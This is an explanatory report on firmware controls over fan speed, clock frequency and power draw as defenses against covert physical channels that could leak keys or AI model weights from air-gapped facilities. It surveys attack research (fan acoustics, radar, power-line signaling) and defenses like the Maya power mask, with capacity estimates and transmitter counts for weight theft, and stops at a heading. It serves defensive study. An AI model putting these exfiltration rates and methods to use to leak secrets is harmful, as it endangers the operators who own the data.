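# Firmware controls on fans, clocks and power draw as a defense against covert physical channels

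## What are these controls, and what leak are they meant to stop?

A server's fan speed, clock frequency and power draw rise and fall with its workload. Firmware controls restrict these changes through settings in the low-level software that comes with the server's chips and circuit boards. They can hold a fan at one speed, lock a clock at one frequency or limit how quickly power draw rises. Operators mostly use them to manage heat, noise and electricity costs, but they also matter for security. Malicious software can send a signal by speeding up a fan or making a processor draw more power, and someone with a microphone or a current meter can read that signal without a network connection to the machine.

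Militaries, banks and research laboratories often protect very sensitive computers from remote attackers with an air gap, which means the computers have no network connection to the outside. Attackers have still got in. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) cites a count of more than 17 malware toolkits aimed at air-gapped networks, many of which travelled on USB drives. One of them, Agent.btz, infected a classified US military network, and the Department of Defense responded by banning removable flash drives.

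Plans for AI security now include air gaps as well. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI labs that want to withstand the most capable state intelligence services by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, a lab would develop, train and internally run its most valuable models on an air-gapped network. Enclaves inside that network would hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave. That limit applies only to the official links, so a signal in fan noise or power draw would bypass it.

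### Sender, signal, receiver

Code that has crossed an air gap can collect data but has no obvious way to send it back. A covert channel is a path by which planted code deliberately sends data through something not meant for communication. It needs the planted code, a physical quantity that the code can vary, and a receiver close enough to measure that quantity. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has built many such channels to show that they work, using fan noise in *Fansmitter* (2016) and current on the power line in *PowerHammer* (2018). Other channels use radio emissions, heat, vibration or status lights. Software vetting targets the code, guards and searches target the receiver, and firmware controls target the physical quantity.

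The US standards agency NIST distinguishes covert channels from side channels in its glossary. A covert channel requires two cooperating entities, one at each end. In a side channel, an attacker infers a secret from power draw, electromagnetic emissions or running time while the program does its ordinary work, with no cooperating sender. The same wire can carry both kinds of leak. A program that leaks by accident does not change its behavior when the owner adds noise, but planted code can slow down, repeat the message and add error correction. A control that defeats passive eavesdropping may therefore only slow a deliberate transmission.

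The threat model assumes that the attacker's code is already running on the server and that a receiver is within range. In Guri's example, the receiver is a smartphone that a malicious insider or visitor carries on the other side of a wall. It could also be a hidden microphone or a sensor clipped to a power cable.

Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, left administrators out of the analysis because they have easier ways to leak information. The relevant threat is people who can get near the machine but cannot log in to it, such as a visitor, a maintenance contractor, or an employee who does not know that their phone has been hacked. Thiergart and colleagues would remove the easiest receivers by banning wireless devices from the protected rooms and requiring two cleared people to be present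 at all times. To counter the remaining receivers, they would build radio shielding into the walls and install dedicated power conditioning. Firmware settings are an option for existing buildings.

Two related threat models need different defenses. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies a thief who has no physical access and smuggles weights out over the network. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "side channel" to include deliberate transmissions. Its adversary is the data center's owner, who may be evading an international agreement and may have hidden transmitters inside the servers. Such an owner also controls the firmware, so firmware settings would not be an effective restraint.

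### From the grid to the GPU

Most of the electricity entering an AI data center goes to its GPUs, the processors that do the training. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the route it takes. A transformer steps the grid's medium voltage down to roughly 480 volts of alternating current, and an uninterruptible power supply provides battery power during interruptions. In the rack, a power shelf (a tray of power supplies) converts the current to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts, and feeds a metal bar that runs past the servers. Converters in each server lower the voltage to about 12 volts, and regulators next to the GPU lower it to about 1 volt. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage requires more current. A rack that draws one megawatt needs about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts, which is why the industry is moving to 800 volts inside the rack.

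A covert channel uses this route in reverse. AI work makes a GPU's power draw alternate between near idle and near its thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that engineers design the chip and its cooling for. Each swing travels back through the regulators, the power shelf and the cable. An electrical signal that leaves a device along its power cable is called a conducted emission. Capacitors and batteries along the way absorb part of each swing, and they absorb fast changes most easily. The reading also depends on where the sensor is, from a single machine at one server's supply to the sum of thousands at the building's transformer.

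Three layers of software and firmware share control over fans, clocks and power. The operating system is the layer nearest to planted code. Firmware on the GPU makes the fast decisions, including dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), the chip's adjustment of its own voltage and clock speed. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board that runs fans, sensors and power even when the main system is off. Details differ between vendors, but the usual division looks like this:

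| | Operating system | GPU firmware | BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | Can often request a change from the BMC | Reports temperature; drives the fan on cards that have one | Sets speed from a fan curve, the rule that links it to measured temperature |
| Clock speed | Sets the permitted range, with administrator rights | Selects the actual clock and voltage within that range | Can force a slowdown near a heat or power limit |
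| Power limit | Sets caps on processors, with administrator rights | Enforces the GPU's cap | Caps the whole server, and on many models each GPU |

An administrator can access these settings in-band, from the server's own operating system, or out-of-band, from a separate management network. Planted code starts in-band, and if it takes over the operating system, it can change any setting the operating system can. An attacker who takes over the BMC gains control from beneath the operating system, which is a separate problem.

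Planted code can work without changing any of these settings. When a program calculates hard for a moment and then pauses, it changes the server's power draw. The GPU's clock responds, the chip warms up, and the fan curve speeds up the fans. Locking every settings menu therefore stops code from changing the settings directly, but not from causing these physical changes through its workload.

### Hold, randomize, filter, deny

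The available controls do one of four things. They can hold a quantity constant, for instance by fixing a fan at one speed. They can randomize it, so that a clock's frequency changes for reasons unrelated to the work. They can filter it, weakening its variation before it reaches a receiver. Power-line filters do this, as does rack energy storage (capacitors or batteries in a rack that charge when demand is low and discharge when it is high). Finally, controls can deny software any access to the setting.

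A formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, gives the most that any channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the usable frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Holding a quantity constant shrinks S, randomizing it raises N, and filtering it shrinks S and usually narrows B as well. Denying access removes one way of producing S. Fans need seconds to change speed, so B is tiny and the channel is slow even in a quiet room. Power draw changes far faster. If a cable lets through a band of 10,000 hertz and the noise is as strong as the signal, the maximum rate is 10,000 bits per second. Reducing that to 1 bit per second would require noise about 14,000 times as strong as the signal, which would be hard to achieve through randomization alone.

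Gligor's manual sorted remedies for covert channels between programs on a shared computer into eliminating the channel, limiting its bandwidth and auditing its use. The first two also apply well to physical channels. In one example, a system that made programs' time measurements less precise weakened covert timing channels but reduced performance by 5 to 6 percent. Auditing applies poorly to physical channels. Guri notes that monitoring for stray signals produces many false alarms, because ordinary equipment gives off similar emissions, and that malware with high privileges can bypass detection inside the operating system. Such malware can also bypass any control that the operating system enforces by itself, which is the main reason to put the control in firmware.

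### What a slow channel can carry

How useful these controls are depends on the size of the secret. An encryption key is typically 256 bits long, so sending it at 1 bit per second takes a little over four minutes. One terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to send at 1,000 bits per second, the rate MIRI gives for PowerHammer. Real transmissions take longer because they also use some bits for synchronization and error correction.

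Other secrets, such as training methods, fall in between. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights or pass them on by word of mouth, but algorithms and ideas spread easily. A 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take 22 hours to leak at 1 bit per second and 80 seconds at 1,000.

The size of the weights already protects them from a single slow channel, so firmware controls mainly add protection for keys, passwords and other short secrets. This matters because a thief who has copied an encrypted disk needs only the key to read it, and a key is short enough to leak through a very slow channel. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues has labs move large volumes of data between sites on such disks.

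A cryptographic key can leak through channels that older guidance would have ignored. The US criteria that Gligor explains suggested reducing covert channels to 1 bit per second where possible and disregarding those below 0.1 bits per second, a rate that leaks a 256-bit key in 43 minutes. Gligor judged a channel of 10,000 bits per second tolerable for a large archive of satellite images, because an hour of leaking would expose less than 0.2 percent of it, but he calculated that a 64-bit key of 1993, used for eight hours, called for a limit of about 0.002 bits per second. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.009 bits per second for a 256-bit key used for eight hours, and less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per second for one used for a year. Replacing keys often is more realistic than enforcing a limit that low.

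Anyone stealing something large is also more likely to be caught, because the theft takes longer. Brown and colleagues model theft with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 percent, a thief who needs a year escapes detection about 3 times in 100, while one who needs four minutes almost always does.

Using many transmitters in parallel could make it feasible to steal model weights. At 1,000 bits per second each, about 250 transmitters would move a terabyte in a year, and about 3,100 would do it in a month. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, at eight to a server, has 12,500 servers that could transmit. The receiver would have difficulty telling the signals apart, because thousands of fans in one hall drown each other out and servers on the same power cable share its capacity. MIRI estimates that ordinary high-security filters leave enough low-frequency band for each cable to carry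 a theoretical maximum of 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second. The 64 cables that feed a block of eight racks could therefore carry 0.64 to 4.3 million bits per second in total, enough to move a terabyte in five months at the low end and three weeks at the high end. The thief would need a sensor on every cable, and nobody has demonstrated anything close to this.

Compressing the model's weights lowers the number of transmitters a thief needs. Brown and colleagues shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they count as a 16-fold reduction, and recovered nearly all of its accuracy with some retraining. They expect larger models to compress further, perhaps 100-fold, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals and have not rebuilt a working model at that ratio. The savings are also smaller if the terabyte of weights is already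 in a compact format. If these reductions applied in full, 16-fold compression would cut the 3,100 transmitters needed for a one-month theft to about 190, and 100-fold compression would cut them to 31. If controls held each transmitter to 1 bit per second, the thief would need 31,000 even with 100-fold compression.

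## Which hides a signal better: constant power, random noise or a planned false pattern?

A control can slow a transmitter to 1 bit per second by weakening its signal or adding noise. Both lower the signal-to-noise ratio S/N, which reduces the maximum rate C in the Shannon–Hartley formula, C = B × log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth. If the signal is a swing in a server's electricity use, S grows with the square of the swing, so halving the swing cuts S to a quarter.

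### Adding noise and shrinking the signal

Suppose the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, so the channel can carry up to 4 bits per second for every hertz of bandwidth. Different defenses change that limit as follows:

| Change | S/N | Maximum rate per hertz (bits per second) | Share of the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 4.00 | 100% |
| Ten times the noise power | 1.5 | 1.32 | 33% |
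| A hundred times the noise power | 0.15 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Signal swings a tenth as large | 0.15 | 0.20 | 5% |

Random noise reduces a covert channel's capacity slowly at first, because capacity depends on the logarithm of one plus the signal-to-noise ratio. Ten times the noise can still leave a third of the capacity. While the signal is much stronger than the noise, doubling the noise removes only about 1 bit per second per hertz, so the first few watts of noise give a defender little protection. Once the noise is much stronger than the signal, each doubling roughly halves the remaining capacity.

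Cutting the swings in power draw to a tenth of their size lowers the signal-to-noise ratio a hundredfold and the channel's capacity about twentyfold. Making the random fluctuations ten times larger has the same effect but usually uses more electricity. If planted code swings a server's draw by 20 watts against background fluctuations of about 5 watts, the defender can either cut the swing to 2 watts or raise the fluctuations to about 50 watts. Many desktop processors cannot vary their draw that much.

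Averaging further weakens noise as a defense, because it lets the message get through, although more slowly. If a sender transmits the same message ten times and the receiver averages the copies, the random fluctuations partly cancel and the noise power drops to a tenth. This restores the original S/N of 15 after a tenfold increase in noise, but the ten copies take ten times as long to send, so the message arrives at no more than 0.4 bits per second per hertz. A good error-correcting code could also get the message through, at a rate closer to the 1.32 in the table.

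An attacker who watches ordinary activity can average too, as long as the computer repeats the same calculation. In a test reported in *SHIELD* (2023), an attacker needed 48 times as many power recordings to extract an encryption key from a reprogrammable chip when random noise was added. An attack that took one hour would then take two days. The noise more than doubled the power use of the circuit it protected. Averaging has also defeated cryptographic chips that randomize their own clocks.

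### Why constant power still leaks

Perfectly constant power would reduce S to zero. In practice, software that holds power steady measures the draw, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. Suppose the target is 60 watts and a program draws 40, so the controller runs dummy calculations that use another 20. When the program jumps to 55 watts, the total rises to 75 until the next measurement. The controller then cuts the dummy work to 5 watts and the total returns to 60. An observer sees a 15-watt spike when the program changes its activity, and the spike is easy to find because the power is flat on either side.

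Keeping a signal constant works much better when hardware can enforce it in advance. In *Defensive ML*, Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues (2023) studied a leak in which one program learns about another by timing its own memory requests. A memory controller can hide the true delay by holding every response until a fixed time has passed. When this padding added an average of 88 processor cycles, the attacker guessed the bits of an encryption key correctly half the time, no better than chance. No other defense in the test was as effective. The padding slowed memory-heavy programs by 17 percent.

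Some chip designers apply the same idea to power. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of defenses for AI chips, describes balanced logic, in which every operation switches the same number of bits whatever the data. This keeps the power draw even without correction. Operators cannot add balanced logic to a server they already own, so they have to rely on feedback.

Holding power steady can also shift the leak from power to timing. *Hot Pixels* (2023), a study of GPUs and ARM processors, describes a three-way trade-off between power draw, speed and heat. When a chip keeps its power within a limit, heavier calculations run more slowly, so anyone who can time the work may learn what steady power was meant to hide.

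### How Maya follows a false pattern

Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, in *Maya*, a paper from 2021, kept the feedback controller but gave it a moving target. Their system makes a computer follow a power mask, a target power pattern that has no connection to the real work. It repeats this cycle 50 times a second:

1. A sensor reads the power draw. Maya uses RAPL, a set of energy counters built into Intel processors, which gives reliable readings every 20 milliseconds.
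2. A mask generator supplies the target for that moment.
3. A controller subtracts the measured draw from the target and calculates how to close the gap.
4. Three actuators change the draw. DVFS raises or lowers the processor's clock and voltage, forced idle time pauses the cores for up to 48 percent of the time, and dummy work burns extra power.

The controller differs from a simple thermostat because it uses the recent past as well as the latest reading. It stores a list of 11 numbers, called its state, that summarizes how the computer has responded so far. In each cycle it calculates:

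action = M₁ × state + M₂ × error

next state = M₃ × state + M₄ × error

The error is the gap between target and measurement, and the four Ms are fixed tables of numbers. The designers obtained these tables by running four sample programs, varying the actuators and fitting a model of how the power draw responded. They built the controller to keep the draw within 10 percent of the target. The calculation takes less than a microsecond, but reading the sensor and changing the settings can take a millisecond or more.

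The mask itself follows another formula:

target = offset + amplitude × sin(2π × frequency × time) + random noise

Real programs contain loops, which show up as regular rhythms in the power draw. The sine wave adds false rhythms to hide them, and the noise spreads the pattern over many frequencies. After every 6 to 120 readings, or 0.12 to 2.4 seconds, the generator picks new random values for the sine wave's offset, amplitude and frequency and for the noise's average and spread. Each switch looks like a program changing its activity. The target always stays below the processor's TDP, and the sine wave stays at or below 25 hertz because 50 readings a second cannot capture a faster one.

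The capacity formula shows why this combination should work better than either part alone. Random changes to the settings add to N but leave the program's own power pattern, S, nearly intact. A controller with a constant target reduces S to the errors it fails to correct, but adds nothing to N. A controller that follows a mask reduces S in the same way and hides the remaining errors among false changes. Even an attacker who knows exactly how Maya works cannot subtract the mask without the random numbers used to generate it.

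### What the mask hid in tests

Pothukuchi and colleagues tried to break Maya on three Intel computers (a 20-core server and two consumer machines). In each test, they trained a neural network on power recordings made while the defense was running, so the attacker had already adapted to it. The network then had to identify what the computer was doing from new recordings.

| What the attacker had to identify | Random settings | Constant power | Power mask | Chance |
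|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 programs was running | 94% | 62% | 14% | 9% |
| Which of 4 videos the computer was compressing | 72% | 90% | 24% | 25% |
| Which of 7 web pages the user was visiting | 51% | 40% | 10% | 14% |

The first two attacks read the processor's own energy counters. For the web pages, the researchers measured power at the electrical outlet every 50 milliseconds, which is closer to what an outsider could do. The mask held all three attacks near chance. On the first test, the attack scored 14 percent against the mask, compared with 9 percent for random guessing, but a network trained only on the mask targets, which contained no information about the programs, scored 12 percent.

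Constant power hid the videos less well than random settings did. Two of the four videos had similar power patterns except for a few peaks. Random changes blurred those peaks, so the attacker's network often confused the two videos, while a constant target made the peaks stand out. On the web pages, constant power lowered the attacker's average accuracy to 40 percent, but the attacker still recognized YouTube 95 percent of the time. A defense that flattens power may therefore protect most activities while leaving a few easy to recognize.

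When Pothukuchi and colleagues averaged 1,000 recordings of each program, the programs still had distinct average patterns under random settings but looked almost identical under the mask. They also ran a standard algorithm for detecting changes in activity, which found all four phases of a financial program under random settings and under constant power. Under the mask it found only false phases, and the recording did not show when the program had finished.

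Compared with an unprotected machine at full speed, random settings increased running time by 127 percent and cut average power by 31 percent. Constant power increased running time by 124 percent and cut average power by 11 percent, while the mask increased running time by 47 percent and cut average power by 29 percent. Energy per job, which is average power multiplied by time, therefore stayed about the same with the mask and roughly doubled with constant power. Part of the gap between the two comes from the constant level the researchers chose, which was often below what the programs would normally draw. A higher level would have slowed the programs less but used more dummy work. The mask moved through a wide range of levels, so programs could run at high power some of the time.

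Nam and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, later found a weakness in the mask. They tested it on another Intel machine with ten programs and a stronger neural network. The network identified the program 91.7 percent of the time without a defense and 22.4 percent of the time with the mask, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Two simpler classifiers stayed near 11 percent against the same mask, so testing with only weak attackers would have missed the leak. Nam and colleagues saw that the controller sometimes fell short of its target when the program's activity changed. If a program started and finished during one long stretch of the mask, an attacker could also tell from the recording how long it had run.

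A result called Fano's inequality turns these accuracies into a minimum leak. With M equally likely programs and an accuracy of p, each recording reveals at least

log₂ M − H(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(M − 1)

bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of an event with probability p. Each recording lasted 10 seconds. It revealed at least 2.6 bits without a defense and at least 0.09 bits with the mask, or about 0.009 bits per second. That is roughly the limit that Gligor's reasoning gives for a 256-bit key used for eight hours. A sender who did nothing except choose which of the ten programs to run could therefore already reach the limit, and one who chose activities that are easier to tell apart might exceed it.

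The mask also raised average power on this machine, from 48 to 95 watts. It had lowered power in the original tests, so its effect depends heavily on how the mask's range compares with the programs' normal draw. Nam and colleagues replaced the random mask with a neural network that chose each distortion from the latest power readings. This cut the attacker's accuracy to 16.8 percent and the average power to 66 watts. They believe the learned mask did better because its distortions were smaller and the controller could follow them more closely, although in theory a mask that responds to the program should leak more than an independent one.

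### Stopping a deliberate sender

These attackers all eavesdropped on ordinary work. Shao, Islam and Ren (2020), in *Your Noise, My Signal*, tested similar defenses against a covert channel. Their planted code varied a computer's power draw without special privileges, and the power supply converted the variation into high-frequency electrical noise on the building's wiring. A receiver plugged into an outlet in another room, 27.4 meters away, read 28.48 bits per second without errors, which is fast enough to receive a 256-bit key in nine seconds.

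The channel worked on all seven computers tested, but less well on some. An iMac reached 15.79 bits per second with a 16 percent bit error rate (the share of bits the receiver misreads). Running other tasks on the sending computer did little to hide the signal. Streaming a video raised the bit error rate from zero to 2.3 percent, copying a large file raised it to 3.5 percent, and training a small neural network raised it to 1.67 percent.

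Besides a backup power supply and a plug-in filter, Shao and colleagues tested two software defenses. One ran heavy calculations at random times. To push the bit error rate above 30 percent, it had to add more than 20 watts on average to a machine that drew about 28 watts when idle, an increase of about 70 percent. Bursts of 15 milliseconds disturbed the channel less than longer ones because they ended before the processor reached a sustained high load.

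A channel with a 30 percent error rate still carries information, because random guessing would get 50 percent of the bits wrong. If errors are independent, each transmitted bit carries at most 1 − H(0.3), or about 0.12 bits of information. The sender transmitted about 30 raw bits per second, which leaves up to 3.6 useful bits per second with ideal error correction. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take a little over a minute to send, and with a 45 percent error rate it would take about 20 minutes.

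The other defense used feedback, much as Maya does. Every 40 milliseconds it chose a random target between 35 and 85 watts, then adjusted the processor's speed and ran dummy calculations to reach it. The receiver could no longer find the marker at the start of each message, so it recovered nothing. File copying ran at nearly its normal speed, and the researchers noticed no effect on word processing or web browsing. Neural-network training, however, slowed when the average target was low, because the defense had to throttle the processor.

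Pothukuchi and colleagues count this result as a success for Maya, but Shao and colleagues used a simpler mask that drew a fresh random value at every step, without the sine wave or the longer phases. Pothukuchi and colleagues had warned against purely random targets because an attacker who records the same activity many times can average out the randomness. Shao's receiver did not average repeated messages, so the test did not expose that weakness.

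### Why the two results differ

Random variation seems to have failed in the Maya tests, where the attacker still identified 94 percent of programs, and partly succeeded in Shao's covert-channel tests, where it corrupted almost a third of the bits. Much of the difference comes from how long each had to read the signal, because noise that disrupts a short reading can have almost no effect on a long one. The attacker in the Maya tests used about five minutes of power readings to choose among 11 programs. That choice is worth about 3.5 bits, so the attacker had almost 90 seconds per bit, while Shao's receiver had 33 milliseconds.

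Shao and colleagues point out that a deliberate sender could transmit each message several times or add error correction, but they left both out of their experiments. Their sender did not change its behavior when the defense came on. Pothukuchi and colleagues made the receiver adaptive by letting their attackers learn from masked recordings, but the programs under observation were ordinary benchmarks that were not designed to be recognizable. Neither study shows how well the mask works against a sender that adapts.

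The effect of sending more slowly is hard to predict. It gives the receiver more time to average out the mask, but it also gives the controller more readings to detect and cancel each change, and feedback generally cancels slow changes better than fast ones. How much of the signal gets through depends on how much of a sustained change the controller leaves uncorrected, which neither study measured.

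Changes faster than the sensor's 20-millisecond interval are a clearer weakness, because the controller cannot respond to each one. Pothukuchi and colleagues let the attacker measure as often as every 2 milliseconds and found that the attack improved little. They explain that the patterns that distinguish ordinary programs last much longer than 20 milliseconds, but a covert sender can choose shorter ones. Maya's designers also excluded attacks that recover encryption keys from the fine detail of a calculation, in which attackers analyze intervals of microseconds or less. They estimate that stopping those attacks would take a dedicated circuit that responds within about 10 nanoseconds.

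Experiments on heat signals inside a chip show how much adaptation can matter. In these channels, one processor core warms up to send data to another, so the data does not leave the machine, but the defender's problem is similar. *Detection of and Countermeasure against Thermal Covert Channel in Many-core Systems* describes a defense that finds the suspicious core and changes its clock speed. It detected 97 percent of attacks and spoiled more than 70 percent of the data packets, with a 3 percent performance penalty on a 64-core system. *Combating Enhanced Thermal Covert Channel in Multi-/Many-Core Systems with Channel-Aware Jamming* examines a sender that changes frequency when it meets interference. This sender was much harder to jam until the defense began to track its frequency. A mask that covers every frequency within its range does not need to track the sender, but it has less power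 at each frequency.

### What the controller has to trust

Maya protects a computer only if the attacker does not tamper with its controller. Pothukuchi and colleagues assume that the firmware or privileged software running the controller is sound. They built it as privileged software, which also depends on the operating system's scheduler and DVFS controls being sound. Planted code with ordinary user rights could not switch the controller off unless it first took over the operating system. They proposed but did not build a firmware version, which would be harder for an attacker to reach and would run with less overhead.

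In a 2022 magazine version of the work, Pothukuchi and colleagues suggest saving power by running Maya only during sensitive moments, such as a login. This works better against eavesdropping than against covert channels. The owner of an ordinary program knows when those moments occur, but planted code can store a password and transmit it hours later, so a defense against covert channels has to run all the time. They also suggest building the dummy load as a power-burning circuit, which would help in both cases because dummy calculations would no longer displace real ones.

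### From CPUs to GPUs

Maya, its 2023 successor and the defenses of Shao and colleagues all ran on CPUs. Nobody appears to have published a test of a feedback-controlled mask on a data-center GPU. GPUs certainly leak information through their power draw. *Energon* (2025) describes reading a GPU's power with ordinary user rights and inferring the size of the network running on it, a type used in language models. The tests included a laptop GPU, which draws far less power than the chips in an AI cluster.

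GPUs also vary their power much faster than Maya can respond. In *Bit2Watt*, a study of how GPU workloads can disturb electrical grids, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) found that software could make a GPU's power draw oscillate more than 6,000 times a second, or about 120 times between two of Maya's readings. A controller with Maya's timing could still shape the slower part of the signal, but it would need faster sensors and actuators, or filters in the power supply, to deal with the rest.

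Hiding a whole training run behind a false pattern looks even harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that attempts to disguise the rhythm of training from a facility's power meter mostly failed or required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. An AI lab protecting its own servers only needs to stop planted code from adding a message to the power draw, and can let outsiders know that it is training a model.

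*TranScope* (2026) proposes enforcing constancy in advance for AI inference, the running of a finished model. Under its "constant-footprint execution", each inference would take the same time, use the same energy and place the same load on the processor's internal parts. This resembles the memory padding that worked perfectly for Nam and colleagues, but it is still only a concept. It would cover only programs that follow the rule, and planted code could still vary the power draw between inferences.

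## Does fixing fan speed stop data leaking through sound?

Fan speed is easier to hold steady than power draw, which programs change directly and a controller can only react to. A fan keeps its speed until its controller changes the setting, so if the BMC holds every fan at one speed, planted code can signal through them only by triggering an emergency. A weaker setting blocks speed commands from software but still lets the fans follow temperature, which code can influence. Neither setting affects the faint sounds that power supplies make.

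### How a fan makes its tone

Each blade sends out a small pulse of air as it passes a fixed part of the casing. The number of pulses per second sets the fan's main tone:

tone in hertz = number of blades × revolutions per minute ÷ 60

A fan with seven blades produces a low hum at about 117 hertz when it spins at 1,000 revolutions per minute. At 4,500 revolutions per minute, the hum rises to 525 hertz, roughly the C above middle C.

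A listener can track a fan's speed by either its pitch or its loudness, because faster fans are much louder. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018), a study of fan noise in data centers, uses an engineering formula in which noise energy grows with the fifth power of airflow, and airflow is proportional to fan speed. By this formula, running a fan 10 percent faster produces about 1.6 times as much noise energy, and doubling its speed produces 32 times as much.

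The Dell servers that Islam and colleagues recorded had seven fans each, and the firmware ran them at different speeds, so the recordings lacked the single clear tone that the formula suggests.

### What attackers have sent through fans

The 2016 version of *Fansmitter* used one Dell desktop and a Samsung phone in a computer lab with seven workstations, several network switches and a running air conditioner. At 1 meter, the phone picked up 3 bits per minute when the fan turned slowly and 15 when it turned fast. At 4 and 8 meters, it picked up 10 bits per minute. The researchers measured these rates with an eight-bit pattern and gave no error rates, so the test does not show how reliably a whole encryption key would arrive. The 2020 journal version covered processor, graphics-card and chassis fans and reached 60 bits per minute per fan at distances of 1 to 8 meters.

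In *GPU-FAN*, Guri (2022) sent small amounts of data to a phone or laptop several meters away using only the fans on graphics cards. The changes in fan speed were too slight for users to notice. Many data-center GPUs have no fan of their own and rely on the server's, so this attack matters more for workstations.

A receiver can also read fan speed by radar, without using sound. In *SpiralSpy* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues pointed a small radar at the fans and measured their speed from the reflections. The radar cost less than $100 and weighed 45 grams. They tested 71 components with fans: 20 GPUs, 20 processor coolers, 20 small connected devices and 11 others, such as chassis fans. Each fan carried 2 bits per second, and three fans together carried 6. Sending a 272-bit text, slightly longer than an encryption key, took three minutes with one fan and two minutes with three.

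The radar read about 99 percent of the bits correctly, both from 8 meters away in the open and from 70 centimeters away through a wall 20 centimeters thick. Its accuracy fell below 80 percent when it was more than 60 degrees to the side of a fan. It could distinguish fan speeds that differed by only 1 percent of the maximum, a difference people in the room would not hear.

| | Receiver | Greatest distance | Highest rate | Time for a 256-bit key at that rate |
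|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fansmitter*, 2016 | Phone | 8 m | 15 bits per minute, at 1 m | 17 minutes |
| *Fansmitter*, 2020 | Phone | 8 m | 60 bits per minute per fan | 4 minutes |
| Li and colleagues | Radar | 8 m | 2 bits per second per fan | 2 minutes |

The times in the table leave out synchronization and error correction.

Both groups discussed countermeasures, but neither tested a constant fan speed. *Fansmitter* lists banning phones from the room, monitoring for suspicious sounds, playing masking noise, soundproofing the case, and switching to quieter fans or water cooling. The physical changes are expensive to make on many machines. Li and colleagues considered a wide empty zone around the computer, radio jamming, and decoy fans, which they expected their receiver to filter out. Wrapping the case in aluminum foil would stop the radar but also block the cooling air. They tested three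 antivirus products, and none flagged the transmitting program.

Both papers also propose preventing software from controlling the fans. Li and colleagues object that this would leave users with noisy fans that use a lot of power, though this is a smaller drawback in a data hall than at a desk.

Fixing a fan's speed protects against both microphones and radar, because a fan that never changes speed can't encode a message. Soundproofing and masking noise do nothing against radar. A constant speed also protects against vibration sensors, which have read data from fans at 0.5 bits per second from 1.6 meters away, according to a comparison by Li and colleagues.

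### A locked fan curve still follows the workload

With a locked fan curve, the baseboard management controller (BMC) rejects speed commands from the operating system and sets fan speed from temperature alone. Planted code can still change the fan speed by alternating heavy computation with pauses to heat and cool the processor.

In *Temperature Attacks* (2009), Brouchier, Kean and colleagues built a covert channel between two programs on one machine, in which one produced heat and the other sensed it. They considered three ways to sense the heat, one of which used fans.

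Fixing the fan speed removes this path because the BMC no longer adjusts the speed to the temperature, unless the temperature reaches a safety limit. A server mode called "performance" or "maximum cooling" may only select a steeper fan curve or a higher minimum speed, which still lets the speed vary with temperature. An operator can check by running a heavy load for several minutes and watching whether the reported fan speeds change.

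Even on a fixed setting, a fan could slow slightly if the supply voltage dips when the processor works harder. The radar in *SpiralSpy* could detect a 1 percent change in speed, so it is safer for the BMC to measure each fan's actual speed and correct it. Nobody seems to have measured how much data such small variations could carry.

### How slowly heat moves a fan

Changing a fan's speed by heating components is slow. When Islam and colleagues raised the power draw of a set of Dell servers from 230 to 845 watts, the fans took about 60 seconds to respond. That delay included the time the components took to warm up and the time the fans took to react. They expected a shorter delay with the smaller power changes that are usual in practice, but did not report measuring it.

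The fans' response also depends on the manufacturer. After a sudden jump in power, the Dell fans ran extremely fast for a while and then settled. Fans in a set of SuperMicro servers sped up moderately at first and sped up more only if the load continued. A short, loud burst is easier to hear than a gradual rise, so the Dell algorithm may help an attacker more.

A delay does not by itself limit how much data gets through. If the fans copied every change in load exactly 60 seconds later, the message would simply arrive a minute late. The limit comes from sluggishness, because a slow fan starts to reverse before it has reached its new speed. Suppose a fan covers 63 percent of the gap to its new speed in 30 seconds, then 63 percent of the remaining gap in the next 30, and so on. If code switches its load on and off for T seconds at a time, the fan's swing, as a share of its full range, is:

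swing = (1 − e^(−T/30)) ÷ (1 + e^(−T/30))

Switching every 60 seconds produces 76 percent of the full swing, switching every 10 seconds produces 17 percent, and switching every second produces less than 2 percent. Since a signal's strength grows with the square of its swing, switching every second gives a signal about 2,000 times weaker than switching every 60 seconds. An attacker therefore has to send data slowly for the fan to be heard.

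Li and colleagues estimated that leaking one bit through the operating system's normal fan control would take about 40 seconds. They considered this impractical, so their attack did not rely on it. The control updates the target speed only every 5 to 60 seconds, and the fan then takes another 10 to 20 seconds to reach that speed. At 40 seconds per bit, a 256-bit key would still leak in just under three hours. If each bit took two minutes, long enough for the Dell fans to respond to a rise and a fall, the key would take about eight and a half hours.

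A locked fan curve could slow *SpiralSpy* by a factor of 80, from 2 bits per second to about 0.025. That is still above the limit of 0.009 bits per second that follows from Gligor's reasoning for a key used for eight hours. These speeds are estimates from fan behavior, and no study appears to have measured how much data a server can send to an outside receiver by using heat alone to change its fan speed.

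### What a constant speed costs

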